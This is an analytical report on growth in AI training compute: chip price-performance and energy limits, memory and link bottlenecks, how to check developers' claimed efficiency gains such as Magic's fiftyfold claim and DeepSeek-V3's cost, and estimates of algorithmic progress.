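Most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Chips calculate with transistors, tiny electrical switches that manufacturers have kept shrinking to fit more in the same area. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 has about 15 billion transistors, and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion. Some of this 14-fold increase comes from using more silicon, because the B200 joins two large pieces into one chip. More silicon costs more and uses more electricity, so a faster chip doesn't necessarily calculate more cheaply.

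In Epoch AI's hardware data, speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose about 110-fold between the same two chips, from 2 × 10¹³ to 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. More transistors account for a factor of 14, which leaves a factor of about 8. Much of that comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiply-and-add operations. Fetching both inputs separately for each operation would mean fetching 128 numbers, but a tensor core fetches the 32 inputs once and uses each four times. On the V100, Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, the tensor cores were four times as fast as the ordinary circuits.

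The arithmetic circuits also need a steady supply of numbers, so manufacturers stack fast memory beside each processor and connect the processors with fast links. Nvidia's current systems link 72 GPUs in a single rack.

According to Epoch AI, 16-bit speed per chip has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, excluding gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that raw speed grew by only about 20% a year, so the rate depends on which chips are included and how speed is measured.

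### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought per dollar spent on AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spending on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

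Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The estimate therefore covers little more than one change of chip generation.

Epoch AI's longer series shows slower growth, about 37% a year. It compares leading data-centre chips at their launch prices, including an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server for each chip. The newer estimate leaves out servers and gives more weight to chips that sell well, so it also rises when buyers switch to better-value chips. The two series also use different price indices. They don't conflict, since 37% lies inside the newer estimate's interval. The lower rate is the safer choice for a forecast that covers several generations.

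A fixed training run shows what these rates mean for a buyer. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need 238 years for this. Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000, so if the chip lasts four years, each year costs $6,500 and the run costs $1.5 million. The other costs in the table assume that every chip trains in 16 bits, reaches the same utilisation and lasts equally long:

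| Chip | Release | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Chip cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.65 | $2.4 million |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.00 | $1.5 million |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 | $0.9 million |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 | $1.0 million |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 5.88 | $0.3 million |

The GB300 costs more per run than the GB200 despite its higher rating. Its advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, where it is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200. The two chips are equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures imply that the GB300's price is about 13% higher, so a developer who doesn't train in 4 bits would pay more for no extra speed.

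Google's chip looks cheapest because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin, and so do the rates Google charges its cloud customers. The costs leave out servers, electricity and buildings.

The cost of the run fell by a factor of 2.7 in the four years from the A100 to the GB200, a gain of about 28% a year. Epoch AI finds a 37-fold improvement between the P100 and the GB300, or about 47% a year, but that period includes the arrival of tensor cores. Any long-run rate therefore depends heavily on which chips it starts and ends with.

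### Advertised and achieved gains

The GPU in Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, can do 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second in training, which the technology site Wccftech lists as a 3.5-fold increase over Blackwell. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 needs. This is a projection for training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month.

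MLPerf Training is a set of standard tests from the industry group MLCommons. As MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains, it measures how fast a system trains a model to a target quality. In November 2026, Nvidia (2026) published Vera Rubin's first results and compared its performance per GPU with that of the GB300:

| Test | Type of training | GPUs | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mixture of experts, pretraining | 1,024 | 2× |
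| gpt-oss 20B | Mixture of experts, pretraining | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense model, pretraining | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning with LoRA | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 128 | 1.4× |

The time on the DeepSeek-V3 test fell from 8.03 to 4.14 minutes. The geometric mean of the seven gains is about 1.6. Vera Rubin's peak 4-bit speed is 2.3 times the GB300's, so the gain on most tests was well below the increase in peak speed.

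The advertised fourfold gain is relative to the older GB200. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, on the June 2026 round, reports that the GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. Multiplying the best results from the two rounds gives a total gain of about 3.2 times, while using the more typical Vera Rubin gain of 1.5 gives 2.4 times. The advertised gain is for a much larger model than any in the tests, so the projection could still prove right, but nothing published so far confirms it.

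These results may improve. Nvidia reports that newer software has already shortened three of the tests, although MLCommons has not verified those runs. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) also reports that the system scaled with about 97% efficiency when Nvidia increased the number of GPUs from 256 to 1,024. But a test that lasts a few minutes can't show how often faulty hardware will interrupt a run of several months.

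Koparkar also reports a provisional gain of more than tenfold in work per watt, but this is for running Kimi K3 as an agent, so it shouldn't go into a forecast of training compute. Gains per GPU also need to be adjusted for price. If a Vera Rubin GPU costs 1.5 times as much as a GB300, work per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.3 in the DeepSeek-V3 test and falls slightly for reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5.

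### The energy bound

Electricity can limit a developer before money does. The operations per watt of leading chips have grown by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and the H100 reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt at 16-bit precision. Efficiency has not kept up with demand, and as of 2025 the power needed to train frontier models was still doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

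Physics sets an upper limit on efficiency. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Real chips use far more energy because each operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them, and current leaks even through transistors that are off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the minimum for each of these losses in CMOS, the transistor technology in today's digital chips. Its central estimate for the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what chips achieved at the time. Even at that limit, one operation would use roughly 70,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

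At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes about 16 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2039. Nvidia's current figures suggest a later date. Nvidia lists 40,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. That is 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule for the whole site, about 1/340 of the limit. At the same rate of improvement, closing that gap would take around 17 years from 2026, or until about 2043.

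The estimate is uncertain, but the date does not depend heavily on it. If the true limit were ten times lower, chips would reach it about seven years sooner. Progress may also slow well before the limit, as each improvement becomes harder than the last. Optical, analogue, neuromorphic and quantum machines might avoid some of these limits, but they are new kinds of computer, not improvements to today's digital chips.

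### Memory and links

Moving numbers has become faster more slowly than calculating with them. The table compares the H100 with Vera Rubin's GPU, using 8-bit arithmetic for both:

| Per GPU | H100 (2022) | Vera Rubin (2026) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 72% |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 19.2 | 55% |
| Link speed, terabytes per second | 0.9 | 3 | 35% |

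The last two Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia's product page. Wccftech lists higher ones, 22 and 3.6 terabytes per second. Nvidia's report on the MLPerf results also gives 3.6 for the links. The higher figures would narrow the gap, but arithmetic speed would still have grown fastest.

Whether memory holds a chip back depends on how often it can reuse each number. To multiply a matrix of p × q weights by the vectors of b tokens, a chip performs 2pqb operations. It must move at least pq weights, qb inputs and pb outputs, so the most it can do per number moved is

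operations per number = 2 ÷ (1/p + 1/q + 1/b)

In 8 bits, each number takes one byte, so a Vera Rubin GPU needs to do about 910 operations per number moved to or from memory to keep its circuits busy, compared with 590 for an H100. Multiplying a 7,000 × 7,000 matrix of weights by a batch of 7,000 tokens allows about 4,700 operations per number. An expert with 7,000 × 2,000 weights that receives only 1,000 tokens allows about 1,200. The GPUs' requirement has been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, memory would start to slow the large matrix in about 15 years and the small expert in less than three.

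Links between chips leave less room for faster arithmetic. A transfer between chips adds no time to training only if it runs during the calculations and takes no longer than they do. In DeepSeek-V3's training, transfers already took about as long as calculations. The ratio of arithmetic speed to link speed has been growing by about 28% a year. At that rate, a run whose transfers now take half as long as its calculations would reach the same point in just under three years. Developers can delay this by sending numbers in fewer bits or by placing experts that often work together on the same chip.

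### Data movement in very large runs

A larger training run needs more chips to finish in the same time, and each chip then gets a smaller share of every batch. Each chip's calculation shrinks faster than the data it must exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled this for three-month runs. Under their baseline assumptions, utilisation starts to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible even at low utilisation.

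The second limit comes from delays that extra chips can't remove. The chips must finish one training step before they start the next, and within each step the data must pass through every layer in order, forwards and then backwards. By the Chinchilla rule, a dense model trained with 10³¹ FLOP needs about 5,800 trillion tokens. With batches of 10 million tokens, training takes 580 million steps, so each step in a three-month run can last only 13 milliseconds. If the model has 200 layers, each forward or backward pass through a layer can take only 34 microseconds, and a huge number of chips must calculate and exchange results in that time.

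The highest estimate of training compute so far is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a tenth of the first threshold, 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute would reach that threshold in about a year and a half if it kept growing 5-fold a year, or in about two and a half years at 2.5-fold. It would reach 10³¹ FLOP in about six years at the faster rate or ten years at the slower one.

Both thresholds can move. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, and Khona and colleagues have already trained models with Muon on batches of up to 100 million tokens. In the example above, batches of that size would allow ten times as much time for each layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that models with fewer, wider layers could permit much larger runs. Faster links and longer training runs help too. The first threshold is therefore better understood as the point where developers must change their models and training methods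 to keep utilisation up.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres have bought so much memory that prices have risen for other buyers. Supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). IDC expects shipments of phones and computers to fall in both 2026 and 2027, which suggests that the shortage will last at least another year.

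Epoch AI's price-performance estimate ends in 2025, so it doesn't include this shortage. If memory makes up a third of a chip's price and then doubles, for example, the chip costs a third more. With price-performance improving 49% a year, that cancels almost nine months of progress. A shortage raises prices only until manufacturers add enough capacity, so it delays progress without lowering the physical limits.

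### A year of chip progress in months

| Gain | Size | Runway at 5× a year | Runway at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of price-performance growth, 2023–2025 rate | 1.49 | 3.0 months | 5.2 months |
| One year of price-performance growth, longer series | 1.37 | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| One year of growth in operations per watt | 1.40 | 2.5 months | 4.4 months |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin, typical test, if the price per GPU is equal | 1.5 | 3.0 months | 5.3 months |

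The trend in training compute already includes almost all of this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth in training compute. Better chips supply about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and only improvement faster than 49% a year would add time beyond what the trend already allows.

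Better chips matter most if spending stops growing. If chips kept improving at their 2023–2025 rate, a fixed budget would buy five times as much compute after four years, whereas recently that increase has taken one year. If the electricity supply were fixed instead of the budget, the same increase would take almost five years.

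## Checking a claimed gain before counting it

A runway is only as reliable as the compute-equivalent gain behind it. Developers who announce a gain usually choose the rival, the test and the list of costs themselves. A reader can check the claim in six steps:

1. Name the baseline, meaning the older method or rival model, and find out how well its developers tuned it.
2. Fix one measure of performance for both methods.
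3. Train both methods at several sizes and fit a curve of loss against compute to each.
4. Pick a loss and divide the compute that the old method needs to reach it by the compute that the new one needs. On a chart with compute along the bottom, this is the horizontal distance between the curves.
5. Repeat the measurement on fresh text from several domains.
6. List what the comparison leaves out, such as failed runs, data preparation and the training of a teacher.

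Poor tuning does the most damage in small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Testing 256 combinations of settings per model size gave an accurate curve, 64 gave a visible but imprecise one, and 4 or 16 were too few to fit a reliable one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need about 37 random tries on the smaller model, and 10 on the larger, for a 95% chance of finding such a setting. A new method given 40 tries can therefore beat an old one given four just because it was tuned more, much as new optimisers beat untuned AdamW.

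Loss is the usual measure because it changes more smoothly with compute than test scores do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. But equal loss implies equal ability only when the models learned from the same data, according to research that Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite. Loss is therefore enough to judge a new optimiser, but judging a new dataset also requires testing what the model can do and measuring loss on more than one kind of text. Paloma, a benchmark by Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), measures loss on 585 domains, from a newspaper's website to a Reddit forum on depression.

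### Steps three and four on simple numbers

Suppose a researcher trains an old and a new method at three sizes and gets these invented losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.09 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.76 | 2.64 |

If the irreducible loss is 1.5, the old method's reducible losses are 2.00, 1.59 and 1.26, and the new method's are 1.80, 1.43 and 1.14. In both columns, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.794, which is 10^(−0.1), so the exponent is 0.1 for both. The gain is

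G = (2.00 ÷ 1.80)^(1/0.1) = 1.11¹⁰ ≈ 2.9

The old method would need 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the loss of 2.64 that the new one reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP. With the same compute, the new method's loss is less than 5% lower, so the vertical distance between the curves makes the gain look small. If the curves' exponents differed, the gain would change with scale, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers would then have to test at many sizes.

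The weak point is the irreducible loss, which the researcher has to estimate. With a value of 1.8, the curve fits the old method's three results to within about 0.01, and the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP is 3.1, almost unchanged. Far beyond the measured runs, the choice matters much more. To reach a loss of 2.2, the old method would need 3.6 × 10²² FLOP if the irreducible loss is 1.5 and 1.2 × 10²³ if it is 1.8. When several curves fit equally well, which one the researcher sees depends on the fitting software, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) explains. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) recommends starting the fit from many different values for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds two checks, predicting a larger run that was left out of the fit and looking for a pattern in the remaining errors.

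### Magic's fiftyfold claim

Magic, a small company that develops coding agents, published *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* on 8 September 2026. The paper reports that Magic's recipe matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, at a cost of about half a million dollars. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and data.

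V4 Pro is a strong baseline. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* dates it to April 2026 and lists Muon and 4-bit experts among its features. But DeepSeek trained it on far more tokens than is Chinchilla-optimal so that the finished model would take less compute to run. By the Chinchilla loss formula for dense models, a model with the optimal balance of parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with about a third of the training compute, though the saving would be smaller for a mixture of experts. Magic doesn't disclose its parameter and token counts, so some of the fiftyfold gain could come from a model that takes less compute to train but more to run.

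As its measure, Magic uses bits per byte. Loss per token is not comparable between models that split text differently, because a longer token is harder to predict. Bits per byte spreads the total loss over the length of the file instead:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

Suppose one model splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.70 nats per token, and another splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 0.80. The first gets 0.25 bits per byte and the second 0.23, so the second predicts the file better despite its higher loss per token.

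Magic trained four models, using about 10²¹ to 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fitted a curve to the results. On private code, V4 Pro gets 0.202 bits per byte after 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Magic's curve reaches that level at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a 48-fold gain. This point lies between Magic's second-largest and largest runs, so the result needs no extrapolation. However, the result is sensitive to measurement error, because near that point a difference of 0.001 bits per byte corresponds to roughly 15 to 35% of the compute. Magic found faults in some of the software for running the rival models and had another company, Fireworks, confirm those models' scores.

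Projections past Magic's largest run are less reliable. Raising compute 14-fold, from 1.12 × 10²² to 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, lowered the loss on code by 0.020. The next tenfold increase lowered it by only 0.008, and progress on the research and mathematics sets slowed similarly.

Magic tested on three main sets. The code came from its own codebase and from private ones that it acquired from other startups. The research set consists of recent papers with few citations. For mathematics, Magic had Kimi K3 write step-by-step solutions to private problems and kept the correct ones. These are the gains over each rival, with two subjects from the research set shown separately:

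| Test set | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29× | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Research papers, all | 24× | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Computer science papers | 62× | 120× | 108× | 69× |
| Mathematics papers | 12× | 21× | 16× | 22× |
| Mathematical reasoning | 72× | 127× | 58× | 15× |

A better optimiser or architecture should help about equally with most subjects. The gain over V4 Pro is 120× on computer science papers but 21× on mathematics papers, which suggests that the choice of training data explains much of the difference. On the reasoning set, a model may also predict Kimi K3's solutions well because it has seen similar AI-written text. That could be why the gain there is 127× over V4 Pro but only 15× over Nemotron, although those two rivals are almost equal on code.

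Magic gave low priority to some of the 167 domains it measured, including local news, sport and facts about notable people. The fiftyfold figure applies to a model meant for code and research, and a general assistant would need a separate estimate.

Overlap between the test documents and Magic's training data probably doesn't explain the gain. Magic removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data or resembled that data too closely. It could not check for overlap with its rivals' training data, but any such overlap would make the rivals look better and Magic's gain look smaller.

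The half-million-dollar figure excludes most of what Magic spent developing its recipe. Magic lists three large runs from earlier generations of the recipe, which together used 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 40 times the compute of the run that matched V4 Pro and two thirds of V4 Pro's own. That total excludes trial runs, and Lourie and colleagues note that experiments now account for most of the cost of developing a model. The comparison of final runs is fair because DeepSeek's total also omits its experiments, but nobody could have developed the recipe for half a million dollars.

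A low loss shows that a base model predicts text well, but not how good a product it would make, because reinforcement learning still has to train it to complete tasks. In a short test of this, Magic's largest model scored above 90% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning that took about 0.2% of its pretraining compute. That is good evidence that the model can do mathematics but little evidence that it can handle long programming jobs. Magic also says that Nemotron's base model is strong but the finished model does poorly on benchmarks, which Magic attributes to weaker training after pretraining. Two days after Magic's report, 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) described how a newer DeepSeek model had overtaken V4 Pro on a broad index of abilities at a third of its size.

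At 5× growth a year, a 12× gain covers 18 months of growth and a 127× gain covers 36, so the tenfold spread only doubles the time. The choice of comparison model matters about as much. Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so Magic's 31× gain over K2 on code shrinks to roughly 12× over K3. For code, 12× seems a more sensible figure for a forecast than 50×. It still doesn't measure the gain over closed frontier models, because Magic could not test their base models.

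### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covered

The sixth step matters most for the best-known cost figure in the field. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training on longer texts took 119,000, and everything afterwards took 5,000. The report states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out the training of the R1-series model that was the source of some of V3's reasoning ability.

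The hours themselves are plausible. Training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second during pretraining, a normal rate for this kind of chip. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million hours from its own formulas.

The mistake was to treat the figure as the cost of building a company like DeepSeek. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the public reaction for this, since DeepSeek had openly stated what the figure left out. SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 H100-generation chips, shared with the investment firm High-Flyer. The V3 run used 2,048 chips and took less than 1% of the chip-hours that 50,000 chips supply in a year.

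A fair comparison sets one final training run against another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, for similar or worse performance. The later figure of $294,000 for DeepSeek's R1 also needs care, because it covers only the reinforcement learning and not the base model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

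### Meta's claim for Muse Spark

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's new recipe matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Following steps three and four, Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance.

Most of the other steps are impossible to check because Meta's text doesn't give the performance measure, the model sizes or the fitted constants. *Life After Llama* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the details Meta did not disclose. Results from small models also don't show whether the gain holds at full size.

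The tenfold gain is measured against Maverick, Meta's own earlier model, and would look smaller against a strong competitor. Magic infers from Meta's results a gain of 3.3× over Kimi K2. At 5× growth a year, that is worth 9 months, compared with 17 for the tenfold gain. The smaller figure is the better guide to how far Meta has moved ahead of other developers.

### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign |
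|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | The new method got many more trial settings, or the developer doesn't give the numbers |
| Outdated baseline | The gain shrinks sharply against a newer model |
| Testing at one size | The claim has a single multiplier and no curve |
| Extrapolating too far | The target loss lies well beyond the largest run |
| Test text that resembles the training data | The gain varies several-fold between subjects |
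| Unequal accounting | One cost covers a final run, the other a whole research programme |
| Wrong horizontal axis | The chart shows dates, tokens or steps instead of FLOP |
| Multiplying separate gains | No run includes all the changes at once |

When a chart shows loss falling by release date, the gain may come from better methods or from larger runs. OpenAI charted its models' losses on code this way, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for a version with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the two causes.

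Multiplying separate gains can greatly overstate the combined gain, even when every measurement is sound. Forethought describes an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues on several small improvements to the transformer. The separate gains multiplied to 3.5×, but a model with all the changes gained only 1.3×.

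## How fast training efficiency has improved overall

Multiplying separate efficiency gains gives a poor estimate of total progress because the gains overlap. Researchers have tried to measure the total directly by estimating how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given performance falls. Their estimates range from about 1.3× to 60× a year, mostly because they measured different things.

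### Early estimates for images and text

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared how much compute different networks needed to reach the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. They trained later networks from public code, mostly with the suggested settings, and noted when each one reached that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as much computation per pass. Between 2012 and 2019, efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7× a year.

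Small choices affect this result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimated that, counting only a model's best guess, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. The second figure would mean an implausible 250,000-fold improvement every year. Only the newest models reach 88%, so there is too little history to measure the rate reliably.

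For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and an older text collection, the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods make parameters and data go further each year:

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

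Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement for parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year even if developers use no more chips. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year (about 1.8× to 6.4×), which people usually round to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a matching range of 2–6× a year, from a 2024 study.

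Extending the trend of 3× a year from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Later papers often quote this total for 2012 to 2023, which would lower the yearly rate to 2.5×. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so it contributed more than better methods did. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. Nobody in 2014 trained a model with enough compute to make such a comparison possible.

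### Why the statistics may mislead

The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result, because developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the most skilled developers also use the most data, the formula attributes their low losses to the data and underestimates progress in methods. If they use less data because they feel less need for it, the formula understates the value of data and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when more skilled developers used more data, and as 93% when they used less.

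Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in their fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn 3× a year into about 1.13×.

Whitfill acknowledges that this calculation is rough. It assumes the whole difference in β comes from developers' choices, whereas Ho and colleagues attribute it to the sizes of the models in their data. Experiments on small models, which don't depend on such statistics, also show faster progress than 1.13×. The criticism is a good reason to doubt the precision of the 3× figure, but not to replace it with 1.13×.

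### Rebuilding a decade of progress from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000× improvement by testing the inventions behind it. The figures here come from the 2026 revision of their study. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one part at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
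|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Modern learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

They then measured the changes together. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts that a modern transformer needs 21.7× less compute than an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The small improvements mentioned earlier, which had a predicted gain of 3.5× and a measured gain of 1.3×, are the changes made to the transformer since 2017.

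Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network are suited to one another, so putting one old part into a modern transformer may do more harm than that part did in the old design. Testing parts one at a time would then exaggerate what each contributed. The size of the overlap is less certain, because it depends on the method. Those measured gains come from fitted curves, while comparing individual training runs gives 5.9× for the full change from the LSTM and 2.7× for the changes since 2017. The overlap is large by either method for the full change, but it could be fairly small for the later changes.

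Even with generous allowances for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the gains at this small scale total only about 76×. The 22,000× figure is nearly 300 times larger. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with scale.

They found one in the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. With irreducible loss removed, the modern transformer's loss falls as C^(−0.093), while the LSTM's falls as C^(−0.067). Setting the two losses equal gives

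gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. Ten times the compute therefore raises the gain about 1.9-fold, and a hundred times raises it 3.6-fold. That is why the gain is 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 but 29× at a loss of 4.4. The early and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, as do transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent, so those gains hardly depend on scale.

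The move from Kaplan's split of parameters and data to Chinchilla's also brings a gain that grows with large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it from published formulas. Extending all the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360×:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
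| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A 3,360× gain from 2012 to 2023 works out to about 2.1× a year. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and the difference could come from better data, inventions the study left out, or errors in the extrapolation.

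### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest transformer run in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, so extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP covers a 65,000-fold increase in compute. If the two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300×, an LSTM would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

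Over such a wide range of compute, a small error in an exponent produces a huge error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they held the other constants in the formula fixed. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, but its total size is very uncertain.

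A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, adds that the scale-dependence measured on tiny models may change at larger scales. He still thinks the result helps explain why estimates of progress have been so high.

The study also assumes that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group fitted a formula to much larger runs, and it gives a gain of about sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and more at higher compute. Gains that depend on scale may therefore be more common than the small experiments indicate.

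### Progress that depends on more compute

A yearly rate of efficiency improvement is hard to interpret when the gain from an innovation depends on scale. If developers adopted the transformer and then invented nothing else, but kept increasing their compute, each new model would beat a hypothetical LSTM by a larger factor than the last, so measured efficiency would keep rising. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series would show no improvement relative to dense transformers if its gain over them is constant, as they assume.

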